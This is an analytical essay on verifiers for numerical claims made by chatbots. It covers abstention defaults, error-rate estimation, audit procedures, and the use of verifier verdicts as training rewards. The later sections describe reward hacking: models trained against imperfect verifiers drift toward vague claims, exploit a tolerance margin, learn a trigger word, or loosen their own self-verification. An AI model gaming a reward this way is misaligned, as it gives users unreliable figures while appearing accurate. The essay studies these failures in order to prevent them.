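
One claim said that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions to the country. The model found the right sentence and reasoned that the claim was false, but then gave the verdict "supported". The rule prevented that wrong verdict, but the claim should have been marked as contradicted. On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%. When a reply is inconsistent, asking the model again would probably be better than reporting a gap in the data.

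Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the researchers switched to much larger collections, including all of Wikipedia. For the Wikipedia claims, the loss was in those that annotators had labelled as lacking evidence. This is plausibly because a larger collection has more passages that look relevant, which makes it harder to recognise that none of them settles the claim. The same could happen when a developer adds more tables to a number checker.

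It isn't always clear when a verifier should abstain. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) treats abstention as correct whenever the search fails to return the matching article. That rule is sensible for judging the model but not the whole verifier, because the search may have missed an article that exists. A verifier should therefore store a reason with each abstention, such as "no such series", "period not covered", "claim ambiguous" or "query failed". Developers can then distinguish query failures, which they need to fix, from missing series, which may be nobody's fault.

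When a claim has several parts, it is safer to give each part its own verdict. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs its checker to answer "not enough info" whenever the table lacks the relevant data, but also not to let a minor unverifiable clause override a supported main claim. Under that second rule, "exports rose 8% because of the new trade deal" could count as supported even if the table confirms only the 8%. Splitting the sentence gives the cause its own verdict, which will usually be "not enough info".

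A verifier can also abstain when the model reports low confidence. Abdaljalil and Serpedin (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found that this substantially reduced errors on scientific claims while still settling a moderate share of them. But confidence only roughly separates right answers from wrong ones. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a randomly chosen right answer by Claude Opus 5.5 had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A confidence threshold also won't catch errors where the model reports high confidence in a column but the database doesn't contain the right one.

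### Three defaults for unsettled claims

When a claim remains unsettled, a verifier can pass it, fail it or mark it as unverified. Jayasekara and Trummer's CEDAR marks a claim as correct if none of its methods produces a query that runs, on the assumption that the data can't settle the claim. If a query runs but no result matches, CEDAR marks the claim as incorrect. The verdict on an unanswerable claim therefore depends on whether the model can write a working query about something related. With recent models, whose queries nearly always run, most unanswerable claims would probably be marked as incorrect.

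Jayasekara and Trummer compare CEDAR to a spell checker. A spell checker, however, underlines the words it doesn't know, which is the opposite default.

Passing unsettled claims reduces false alarms but lets more errors through. For the hypothetical verifier that checked 900 correct claims and 100 incorrect ones, this policy would cut the false rejection rate from 15% to 5% but raise the false acceptance rate from 10% to 30%.

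The choice of how to handle unsettled claims matters most when coverage is low, as it was for DataGemma, which found data for fewer than half of its questions. Suppose a chatbot states 1,000 figures, and 90% of those the verifier can settle are right. Assume also that the verifier makes no mistakes in checking them.

| | Coverage of 30% | Coverage of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 270 | 540 |
| Contradicted | 30 | 60 |
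| Unsettled | 700 | 400 |
| Reported accuracy if unsettled claims pass | 97% | 94% |
| Reported accuracy if unsettled claims fail | 27% | 54% |
| Reported accuracy among settled claims only | 90% | 90% |

The chatbot's answers are the same in both columns, and only the verifier has improved. If unsettled claims pass, the improvement makes the chatbot look worse. If they fail, the chatbot seems to have become twice as accurate. With coverage k and accuracy a among settled claims, the reported accuracy is 1 − k(1 − a) when unsettled claims pass and ka when they fail. At 30% coverage, halving the chatbot's error rate on settled claims from 10% to 5% would raise its reported accuracy only from 97% to 98.5% when unsettled claims pass.

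The default treatment of unsettled claims can also change which model looks best. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write memos about public companies and checked 77,272 claims from the memos against company documents. They didn't count unsettled claims as errors.

| Agent and model | Contradicted | Unsettled | Sum of the two |
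|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 1.77% | 5.19% | 6.96% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28% | 10.57% | 11.85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.17% | 7.92% | 9.09% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 1.19% | 6.71% | 7.90% |

Codex has the highest error rate if unsettled claims pass and the lowest if they fail. In each row, the unsettled claims outnumber the contradicted ones by about three to eight times, so the default has more influence on the result than the errors that the verifier found. (Another 27% to 42% of the claims were supported only in part, which leaves still more room for interpretation.)

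Unsettled claims may also be worse than the rest. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos found claims about events after the period the documents covered. The verifier tended to leave these unsettled because nothing in the documents directly contradicted them, even when a memo's whole outlook depended on them.

For most purposes, the best default is to mark the claim as unverified and report coverage alongside accuracy on the settled claims. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) likewise uses coverage and error on accepted cases to describe a checker that may abstain. Passing unsettled claims is defensible in a writing aid whose users would otherwise switch it off, but it would be risky in training, where a model could learn to produce more figures that nobody can check. Failing them makes sense for claims such as drug doses, where a person should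 review any figure the verifier couldn't confirm.

Accuracy among the settled claims is still not an estimate of accuracy across all claims. With 30% coverage, the chatbot's true accuracy in the example could be from 27% to 97%. Checking a random sample of the unsettled claims by hand narrows this range a lot. If 70 out of 100 sampled claims are right, the best estimate for all 1,000 figures is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70%, or 76%, with a margin of error of about six points.

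## Measuring how often the verifier is wrong

Papers on number checkers usually report precision, recall and F1. A developer choosing a checker needs its false acceptance and false rejection rates instead, and can often work them out from the published scores.

### From published scores to error rates

Jayasekara and Trummer report that CEDAR, a checker that uses language models to translate claims into SQL, had a precision of 59.7% and a recall of 89.6% on 392 claims. Few whole-number counts of claims give both percentages. One set that fits is that CEDAR caught 43 of 48 wrong claims and flagged 72 claims in all. The next set is twice as large, which would make 24% of the claims wrong, but Jo and colleagues found that only about 12% were.

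| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 315 | 29 | 344 |
| Wrong claims | 5 | 43 | 48 |

CEDAR's false acceptance rate is therefore 5 out of 48 wrong claims, or 10.4%, and its false rejection rate is 29 out of 344 correct claims, or 8.4%. These counts are reconstructed from the rounded percentages. AggChecker's scores in the same comparison support the reconstruction, because they also fit 48 wrong claims, with 34 caught and 60 false alarms. Since CEDAR marks a claim as correct when none of its queries runs, some of the five wrong claims it accepted may be ones it could not check.

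Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. CEDAR gave the right verdict on 358 of the 392 claims, or 91%, but a program that accepted every claim would have scored 88%.

Precision can mislead too, because it depends on how many of the claims are wrong. On 100 claims from TabFact, CEDAR's precision was 87.9%, far higher than on AggChecker's claims. The simplest counts that fit are 34 wrong claims, 29 of them caught, and four false alarms. That gives a false acceptance rate of 14.7%, slightly worse than on AggChecker's claims. If 34% of AggChecker's claims had been wrong, CEDAR's precision there would have been about 85% with the same error rates, so nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the difference in the share of wrong claims.

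### The same verifier with a different generator

A reader who sees a check mark wants to know how likely the claim is to be wrong anyway. This depends on the generator, the model that wrote the claims, as well as on the verifier. If w is the share of claims that are wrong, A is the false acceptance rate and R is the false rejection rate, then:

Share of accepted claims that are wrong = wA ÷ (wA + (1 − w)(1 − R))

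The table applies CEDAR's reconstructed rates to four generators.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Accepted claims that are wrong | Flagged claims that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 12% (the test set) | 1.6% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 9% |
| 80% | 31% | 2% |

With these rates, acceptance divides the odds that a claim is wrong by about 8.8, however often the generator errs. If the generator is usually right, the remaining risk is tiny. If it gets about four out of five figures wrong, as ChatGPT did in the IMF's test, nearly a third of the accepted figures would be wrong. A developer shouldn't promise users that "98% of verified figures are correct" without saying which model wrote them.

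The calculation also assumes that the verifier's two error rates stay the same when the generator changes. They may not, because another generator can make different kinds of mistakes.

### Real claims checked against text

*NUMTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest collection of real numerical claims, now called QuanTemp, which contains 15,514 English claims from 45 fact-checking websites. About 19% of the claims are true, 58% are false and 23% are "conflicting", a label for claims that are partly true or have mixed evidence. Chatbot output has a very different mix, since fact-checkers choose claims that look suspicious.

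The evidence consists of about 423,000 snippets of web text. V and colleagues removed results from more than 150 fact-checking domains so that a program couldn't copy a published verdict. Their best system had a macro-F1 of 58.3%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label, so rare labels count as much as common ones.

CheckThat!, an annual competition for fact-checking software, used QuanTemp in 2025 and added new English test claims and claims in Spanish and Arabic. The team LIS won in all three languages, with macro-F1 scores of 59.5% in English, 50.3% in Spanish and 96.2% in Arabic. A program that called every English claim false would have scored about 26%. V, Setty and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* that LIS was the only team to beat the original English baseline, and that its lead did not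 seem statistically significant.

They attribute the high Arabic score partly to the lack of a "conflicting" label. This can't fully explain it, because the runner-up had the same two labels and scored only 63.5%. LIS also searched for evidence by meaning and trained its model on the task.

In the 2026 competition, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), each training claim came with 20 written chains of reasoning from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Teams had to build a verifier that ranked such chains by how well they led to the right verdict, and then gave its own verdict. The organisers scored the verdicts by macro-F1 and the ranking by Recall@5, the share of a claim's useful chains that appear in the top five.

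*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) describes an entry that had a macro-F1 of 59.0% in English and a Recall@5 of 24.8%. The recall looks worse than it is because, when all 20 chains reach the right verdict, the top five can contain only a quarter of them. The entry did poorly on conflicting claims, with an F1 of 12.7%. Splitting claims into simpler parts lowered the overall macro-F1 to 55.8%, possibly because the model that did the splitting was small.

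Sinha and Shrestha describe giving their verifier the claim and a proposed verdict, but not the evidence. This suggests that a verifier can score fairly well by recognising what false claims sound like, although theirs had indirect help from the evidence, because the proposed verdicts came from a model that had read it. Anyone testing a number checker should also run it without the data, to see how much its score depends on them.

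We can learn little from these results about a checker that queries tables. One of QuanTemp's claims is that US families earning $86,000 would pay an average of $794 more under a Republican tax plan. The evidence gives $794 as the average only for the 8 million households whose taxes would rise, so the claim is false. A program that searched the text for the number would find a match. A verifier that queried a table of households would have to calculate the average over all families at that income, and its likely mistake would be a wrong filter in the query.

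The tests also differ in what counts as a right answer. In a table-based test, the right verdict is usually the one that follows from the table, so a perfect score is possible. QuanTemp's labels come from fact-checkers who did their own research, and the snippets may not contain what they found. A verifier can therefore reach a reasonable verdict from the snippets and still be marked wrong. When the evidence is text, a language model also tends to compare the two numbers itself, whereas a table-based checker can leave the comparison to ordinary code.

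### Altering the numbers in true claims

A true claim and a matching article share many words, so a model may accept the claim without checking the number closely. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) tested this by changing the numbers in QuanTemp claims while leaving the evidence unchanged. They started with 260 true and 604 false claims, applied six kinds of change, and checked the results by hand.

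The table shows how often three models accepted claims that were true until a change made them false. The models received the evidence and instructions but no examples. The last row shows the false rejection rate on the original true claims.

| Change to a true claim | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 10% and written in words | 14% | 16% | 31% |
| "About" a value 40–50% too high or too low | 6% | 5% | 12% |
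| A range that excludes the true value | 8% | 7% | 18% |
| A random number of the same length | 11% | 3% | 9% |
| A minus sign before a percentage | 67% | 45% | 37% |
| Digits replaced by # signs | 80% | 74% | 89% |
| Original true claims rejected | 24% | 17% | 13% |

The last two changes caused the worst failures but are the least relevant to a number checker. Models often treated the minus sign as a typo and filled in the # signs from the evidence. A claim without a number should arguably be labelled "not enough information" rather than "false", and a checker that first extracts the figures would have nothing to look up.

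The 10% errors are more worrying. The main difficulty was probably that the wrong value was close to the right one, not that the number was written in words, since GPT-5 and Llama accepted true claims about equally often whether or not the correct number was in words. GPT-5's low acceptance rates are also partly due to a general tendency to reject claims, since it rejected almost a quarter of the unaltered true claims.

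Some changes that kept a claim true caused false rejections. When Aarnes and Setty replaced an exact figure with a range around it, Gemini accepted 44% of the claims, down from 83% for the originals. Chatbots often give ranges, so an audit should include claims that contain ranges.

Adding an example of each kind of altered claim to the prompt made the models stricter. With extended reasoning on, Gemini caught 88% of the misplaced minus signs, up from 59%, but its acceptance of unaltered true claims fell from 72% to 63%. One model had dismissed the difference between a claimed $330,000 and the $300,000 in the evidence as minor, but called the claim false when given the examples. A prompt like this partly raises the threshold for accepting any claim, so a developer who measures only the errors caught will overrate it.

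### What training repaired

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (October 2026), the same researchers, Aarnes and Setty, trained small open models from the Qwen3 family on a mixture of original and altered claims, instead of relying on prompting. They supplied the right evidence each time, so the results exclude search errors. The scores below are for true claims and, in the last column, for originally true claims that had been altered to make them false.

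| Model | Accepted original true claims | Rejected altered claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 86.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original claims only | 95.8% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on original and altered claims | 93.2% | 97.7% |

The fourth row is the most important for test design. The model given ordinary training scored very well on ordinary true claims but accepted 91% of the altered ones. It had learned to confirm claims that resembled the evidence, whatever the number was. A test set without altered numbers would not have revealed this.

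Part of the gap between the trained Qwen model and GPT-5.4 Pro comes from # signs and minus signs, which GPT-5.4 Pro handled badly. Excluding those, GPT-5.4 Pro rejected about 90% of the altered claims, compared with 97% for the trained model. That is still a big difference, because it lowers the false acceptance rate from about 10% to 3%. Neither of the commercial models is current, so late-2026 models may do better without training.

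The trained model improved most on near misses. This table includes altered versions of claims that were already false, which are easier, so the scores are higher than they would be for true claims alone.

| Change in the number | Claims | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same value, reworded) | 1,373 | 90.2% | 96.1% |
| Up to 10% | 399 | 88.0% | 95.5% |
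| 10–25% | 345 | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 25–50% | 661 | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| 50–100% | 513 | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| More than 100% | 503 | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Aarnes and Setty argue that a model that had only learned to spot edited text would have improved equally at all distances, or most where the edit was obvious. This is fairly convincing, but their next experiment shows that the model hadn't learned to compare numbers in general.

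They tested it on VitaminC, which pairs a claim with a Wikipedia sentence before and after an edit. Here the claim stays the same and the number in the evidence changes. The trained model's accuracy was 78.4%, well below the untrained model's 91.0%. The trained model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had earned more than $25 million. It seems to have checked whether the numbers were close and ignored "more than".

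Training on both collections fixed the problem, with 98.3% accuracy on VitaminC and 98.2% on QuanTemp. Training on VitaminC alone gave only 80.9% on QuanTemp. Training fixed the kinds of error that the examples covered, but other gaps are likely. For instance, the tests did not cover unit conversions or numbers in tables. For a simple comparison such as 24.9 with 25, ordinary code uses less compute and is more reliable than a trained model, provided the checker has interpreted the words correctly.

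How unusable replies are counted can change the results more than training does. On Spanish claims, the untrained model failed to give a readable verdict 45% of the time. Its accuracy was 96.4% if those replies are ignored and 53.3% if they count as errors. False claims dominated the Spanish test so heavily that training raised accuracy on readable replies by only about a point, to 97.4%. But the share of altered true claims that the model accepted fell from 26% to 3%, although the 26% is based on only 175 readable replies.

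### Choosing the test claims

Synthetic claims are easy to produce, and their creator knows which ones are wrong, but a program's errors may not resemble a chatbot's. Doubling a value tests little beyond the verifier's basic competence, because real errors tend to be smaller. It is better to replace the correct figure with another real figure from the same source, because models make this mistake when they read the wrong row. The replacement could be the previous year's value, the neighbouring region's value, or net debt instead of gross debt.

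Natural claims contain the right kinds of error but not many of them. If a chatbot gets 2% of its figures wrong, a tester has to check 15,000 figures by hand to find 300 errors. It is more efficient to run the verifier first and then check a random sample from each verdict. Suppose it has processed 10,000 claims, with these made-up results:

| Verdict | Claims | Checked by hand | Found to be wrong | Estimated wrong claims in total |
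|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |
| Contradicted | 600 | 300 | 120 | 240 |
| Not enough information | 400 | 300 | 45 | 60 |

Only 2% of the supported claims are wrong, but the verifier accepts an estimated 180 of the 480 wrong claims, a false acceptance rate of 37.5%. It rejects 700 of the 9,520 correct claims, a false rejection rate of 7.4%. The false acceptance rate is very uncertain because it depends on just six errors. The true share of wrong claims among those supported could plausibly be from 0.9% to 4.3%, which would put the false acceptance rate between about 22% and 56%. The tester should therefore spend most of the remaining effort on supported claims, even though nearly all of them will be right.

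Published tests have the same problem. CEDAR accepted 5 of 48 wrong claims, a false acceptance rate of 10.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.5% to 23%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 392 claims in the test come from only 56 documents and claims in the same document tend to share difficulties. Even if CEDAR had caught all 48 errors, a false acceptance rate of 6% would still have been plausible. In general, if a verifier accepts none of n wrong claims, its underlying false acceptance rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 wrong claims, with none accepted.

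Labeling mistakes distort the measured false acceptance rate most when wrong claims are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and people mislabel 2% of the right claims and 2% of the wrong ones. They will label 19 right claims as wrong and one wrong claim as right. A perfect verifier will accept those 19 claims, so it will appear to have accepted 19 of 68 wrong claims, a false acceptance rate of 28%. Having someone recheck every claim on which the verifier and the label disagree would correct these mistakes. It would miss claims that both got wrong, so someone also needs to recheck a sample of the claims on which they agree.

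A good score on one set of claims may not carry over to another. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, trained a model that had a macro-F1 of 94.5% on claims set aside from the competition's data but only 42% on the official test. They suspect that the model had learned patterns specific to the first set. But an untrained model given full documents as evidence also fell, from 61% to 40%, so training can't be the whole cause. Perhaps some documents in the first set revealed the verdict.

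The same thing can happen when a developer upgrades the chatbot. Suppose a verifier catches 98% of gross errors and 75% of near misses. If the old chatbot makes 60 gross errors and 40 near misses, the verifier accepts about 11% of these errors. If the new one makes only two gross errors and 18 near misses, it accepts about 23%. Fewer wrong figures reach the reader, but the false acceptance rate has doubled without any change to the verifier. A false acceptance rate measured on an older model's output is therefore likely to be too low for a newer one.

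### A procedure for auditing a verifier

1. Freeze everything that affects a verdict: the verifier's model and prompts, the comparison policy and a dated copy of the source data.
2. Collect several thousand claims from the chatbot that the verifier will check, on the topics that users ask about. Keep them out of training and prompt design.
3. Run the verifier and draw a random sample from each verdict, with the largest from "supported". Count unreadable replies separately.
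4. Have two people look up each sampled figure in the source without seeing the verdict. Ask a third person to settle disagreements, and recheck the cases where the verifier and the label differ.
5. Scale the samples up to the full set, as in the table above, and calculate the false acceptance rate, false rejection rate and coverage. Publish the raw counts and confidence intervals alongside them.
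6. Plant at least 300 realistic errors in claims that people have confirmed, and report the false acceptance rate by size and type of error. Include correct figures that are rounded, written in words or given as ranges, to test for false rejections.
7. Run the verifier again with the data withheld. If the score barely drops, the verifier is judging the wording.
8. Repeat the hand-checked sample whenever the chatbot, the verifier or the source changes, and rerun the planted errors whenever the verifier, the source or the comparison policy does.

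## Turning verdicts into a training reward

When a verifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, it influences which figures the model later states, so the verifier's errors can become more common as training continues.

### The expected reward for one claim

Suppose a model earns one point when the verifier marks a claim as supported, and nothing otherwise. Let p be the chance that the claim is right, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. A right claim earns the point with probability 1 − b and a wrong one with probability a, so:

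Expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − b)

The factor 1 − a − b, known as Youden's index, sets how much the expected reward rises with accuracy. For a verifier that passes 10% of wrong claims (a) and rejects 15% of right ones (b), it is 0.75. If the model's accuracy improves from 60% to 70%, its expected reward rises from 0.55 to 0.625, an increase of 0.075 instead of the 0.1 that a perfect verifier would give. The expected reward would fall as accuracy rose only if a and b added up to more than 1, meaning that the verifier passed a larger share of wrong claims than of right ones.

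The first term, a, makes little difference in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one. The program then subtracts the group's average score, which cancels any bonus that every answer receives, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely.

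### When the model can choose what to claim

The formula is reassuring only if a and b are the same for every claim. In practice, a verifier is better at checking some claims than others. In a made-up example, "GDP grew 5.7% in 2024" has one reference value, but "growth has been around 5% lately" leaves the verifier to pick a period, and growth in some period may well have been close to 5%.

| | Share that are right (p) | Wrong claims accepted (a) | Right claims rejected (b) | Expected reward |
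|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise claims | 60% | 2% | 8% | 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.56 |
| Vague claims | 30% | 50% | 5% | 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.635 |

Within each row, a more accurate model still gets a higher reward. But vague claims get a higher reward than precise ones even though they are right half as often, so training will make them more common. This happens without any intent on the model's part, because its vaguer answers tend to score above the group's average.

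An audit before training could easily miss the problem. If 5% of the model's claims are vague at the start, the verifier's overall false acceptance rate is only about 6%. If training then leads the model to make only vague claims, the average reward rises from 0.56 to 0.635, while accuracy falls from 58.5% to 30% and the false acceptance rate rises to 50%. In this example, precise claims would earn a higher average reward than vague ones only if the verifier accepted fewer than about 39% of the wrong vague claims.

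### Random errors

Most of the theory covers random errors. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed mathematically that under GRPO the sign of 1 − a − b determines whether a model improves or gets worse. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs, and randomly flipped the verdicts of the tests that scored it. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of validation problems. The results are averages over five runs.

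| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The third and fourth rows have the same index, but false acceptance did more harm. Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances are especially dangerous. Their formula, which divides the index by the standard deviation of the rewards, suggests a narrower conclusion, that false acceptances do more harm when the model is usually wrong. In that case, a verifier that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards most of the group, so a right answer's reward is only slightly above the group's average. If the verifier instead rejects 70% of right answers, it rewards very few, but all of those are right, and GRPO gives them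 a lot of weight. At the model's starting accuracy, the formula implies that the model learns about 2.3 times as fast with the false rejections as with the false acceptances.

However, the formula is symmetrical, so it implies that a model that is right 90% of the time would learn about 2.6 times as fast with the false acceptances as with the false rejections. Random false rejections should therefore be the bigger problem for a late-2026 model that gets most figures right. The experiment couldn't show this because its model never solved more than about a fifth of the problems.

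Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write programs, but mostly flipped the verdicts on a whole group of answers at once. When they flipped up to 20% of groups, the average score of their main model, Qwen3 8B, stayed within one percentage point of its score with error-free tests. It stayed within about two points at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. These results are quite uncertain because they used only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting. The true loss at 20% could be almost three points.

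Flipping every verdict in a group does less harm than flipping individual verdicts, because it exactly reverses the ranking of the answers instead of scrambling it. If 20% of groups are flipped, they cancel out another 20%, and on average 60% of the training signal remains. At a rate of 10%, flipping individual verdicts lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping whole groups lowered it to 0.891. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they point out that their method can't show which type of error is worse.

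Tolerance for random errors also depends on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies, including an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for some questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% without the flips, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

Random errors seem to lower a model's final accuracy, although Rad and colleagues predict that they only slow learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a test of this prediction on school maths problems, using two small Qwen models. Having the models write more answers per question did not close the accuracy gap, even with a large increase in computation. One possible reason, from Rad and colleagues' own theory, is the penalty developers often add to keep the model close to its starting point.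 With this penalty, a weaker signal leads to a lower final accuracy.

### Errors that repeat

A number checker's errors are often systematic. If its copy of a statistic is out of date, it will reject the current figure and accept the old one every time the question comes up. For that question, the error rates a and b are both close to 1, so the model learns the old figure even if the checker's average error rates are low.

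*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong reference answer "active" if the model sometimes produces it, because training can reinforce only answers that the model produces. A reference value with a random typo would rarely be active, but last year's growth rate mistakenly used as the reference probably would be, since the model may remember it from its training data.

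*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost by training on wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes. At least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right in earlier research that had reported models learning well from entirely wrong answers. After removing those correct answers, Zhu and Kang found that training on the rest left Qwen2.5-Math-7B 8 to 10 points less accurate than training on correct answers. The loss was 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with little harm in most settings when up to 30% of the answers were wrong and large differences between models and subjects above that.

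Zhu and Kang also tested how real mistakes affect training on questions paired with SQL queries, which are closer to a number checker's work. They checked 600 examples from BIRD and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the originals were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples. ClaimDB's claims also come from BIRD, so some of its labels are probably wrong too.

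A lenient comparison policy also causes repeated errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using verifiers that made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows each model's accuracy on new problems.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
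| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains a certain word | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting answers within 10% of the correct value harmed training far more than accepting half of all wrong answers at random. The models learned to get close, and after about 50 training steps the verifier was accepting nearly every answer. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal, so learning stalled. A tolerance on only one side of the correct value did even more damage, although it accepts fewer wrong answers, probably because it pushes the model to guess consistently high or low.

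A model that can already do the task may need an even stricter tolerance. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that already followed instructions, accuracy fell during training at every tolerance they tried except 0.01%, where it levelled off. This is strong evidence against allowing a 5% margin for "about" in training, even though that margin may be reasonable for readers.

Repeated false rejections tend to be less harmful because the model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese and kept improving. If a verifier can't parse "$4.6 billion", the model would presumably learn to write the number out in full, which is harder to read but still accurate. But if the verifier rejects every answer on a topic, the model can't learn anything about that topic from the reward.

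So the evidence doesn't show whether random false acceptances or random false rejections are worse in general. In the table, rejections were worse for OLMo and acceptances for Qwen. When a model can learn to trigger the errors, false acceptances are clearly worse. Most of this evidence comes from maths and programming, and Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. It is uncertain how well the results apply to official statistics.

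### Which corrections work

A developer who knows a and b can use the expected-reward formula to correct each reward by subtracting a and dividing the result by 1 − a − b. With a = 10% and b = 15%, a claim judged supported then earns 1.2 points and any other claim loses 0.13. On average, right claims earn 1 and wrong ones 0. The smaller 1 − a − b is, the more the division magnifies chance variation. The correction has to come after GRPO's scaling, which would otherwise cancel it.

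Corrections of this kind have had some success. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the error rates before adjusting the training signal, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on maths. They also describe a method by Cai and colleagues that needs only the false rejection rate. The method estimates this rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers added false rejections that depended on the answer's format, but gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers.

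Correcting every reward by the same formula still leaves vague claims with higher rewards than precise ones. To fix this, the developer would have to identify the kinds of claim beforehand and use separate error rates for each. Cai and colleagues' method also failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, even with the true error rates, because the errors depended on the question. Correcting the reference answers did work, and developers of number checkers can often do that by fetching a fresh copy of the data from the publisher.

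Rechecking rejected answers can also help. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of the answers a maths checker rejected were correct. Having a small model recheck only the rejections added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6% slower. But rechecking only rejections cannot lower the false acceptance rate and will usually raise it, so I would be wary of using it for claims that a model can easily make vague.

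Egashira and colleagues used an error-free verifier on some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the damage from the 10% tolerance. They needed it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by the trigger word, and the model still kept using the word. For a number checker, the accurate verifier used on some steps could be a person or a slower program that checks several sources.

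The verifier should also stay fixed while the model learns. In *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026), a model served as its own verifier without safeguards, and its score on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Training had made the verifier more lenient rather than improving the answers. A number checker that uses the model being trained to write its queries could fail in the same way, so the developer should use a separate model or a frozen copy.

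### One score per figure or one per answer

The simplest reward for a whole answer is one point if the verifier supports every figure in it. This strongly discourages detail. With a false rejection rate of 15% and independent errors, the verifier will pass a completely correct answer 85% of the time if it contains one figure, 20% if it contains ten and about 0.15% if it contains 40. Failing an answer only when the verifier contradicts a figure discourages detail less. If the verifier wrongly contradicts 5% of correct figures, the corresponding pass rates are 95%, 60% and 13%.

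Scoring each figure and averaging the results avoids this problem and makes the reward less random. Dash and colleagues show that if the verifier's errors are independent, the variance of an average over K verdicts is at most 1/(4K). That is at most 0.025 for ten figures, compared with up to 0.25 for a single verdict. The benefit is smaller if one mistake, such as picking the wrong table, affects every figure in the answer.

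The drawback of averaging is partial credit. An answer with nine right figures and one wrong drug dose scores 0.9, although a patient might prefer no answer. If only fully correct answers are acceptable, an answer with eight right figures out of ten should score zero, but the verifier with error rates of 10% and 15% will give it about 0.7 on average. By Dash and colleagues' measure of error, a single verdict on the whole answer would be worse than averaging only if the verifier wrongly accepted more than about half of such answers. Partial credit seems reasonable for a briefing with 40 economic figures. For doses, a developer could keep the average but reserve most of the reward for answers without errors.

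Even when the reward is an average, training doesn't single out the wrong figure, because GRPO raises or lowers the probability of the whole answer. Some methods attach rewards to individual sentences. FactAlign, for example, labels each sentence, as well as the whole answer, as desirable or undesirable. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce FactAlign and four other training methods.

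### Share or count

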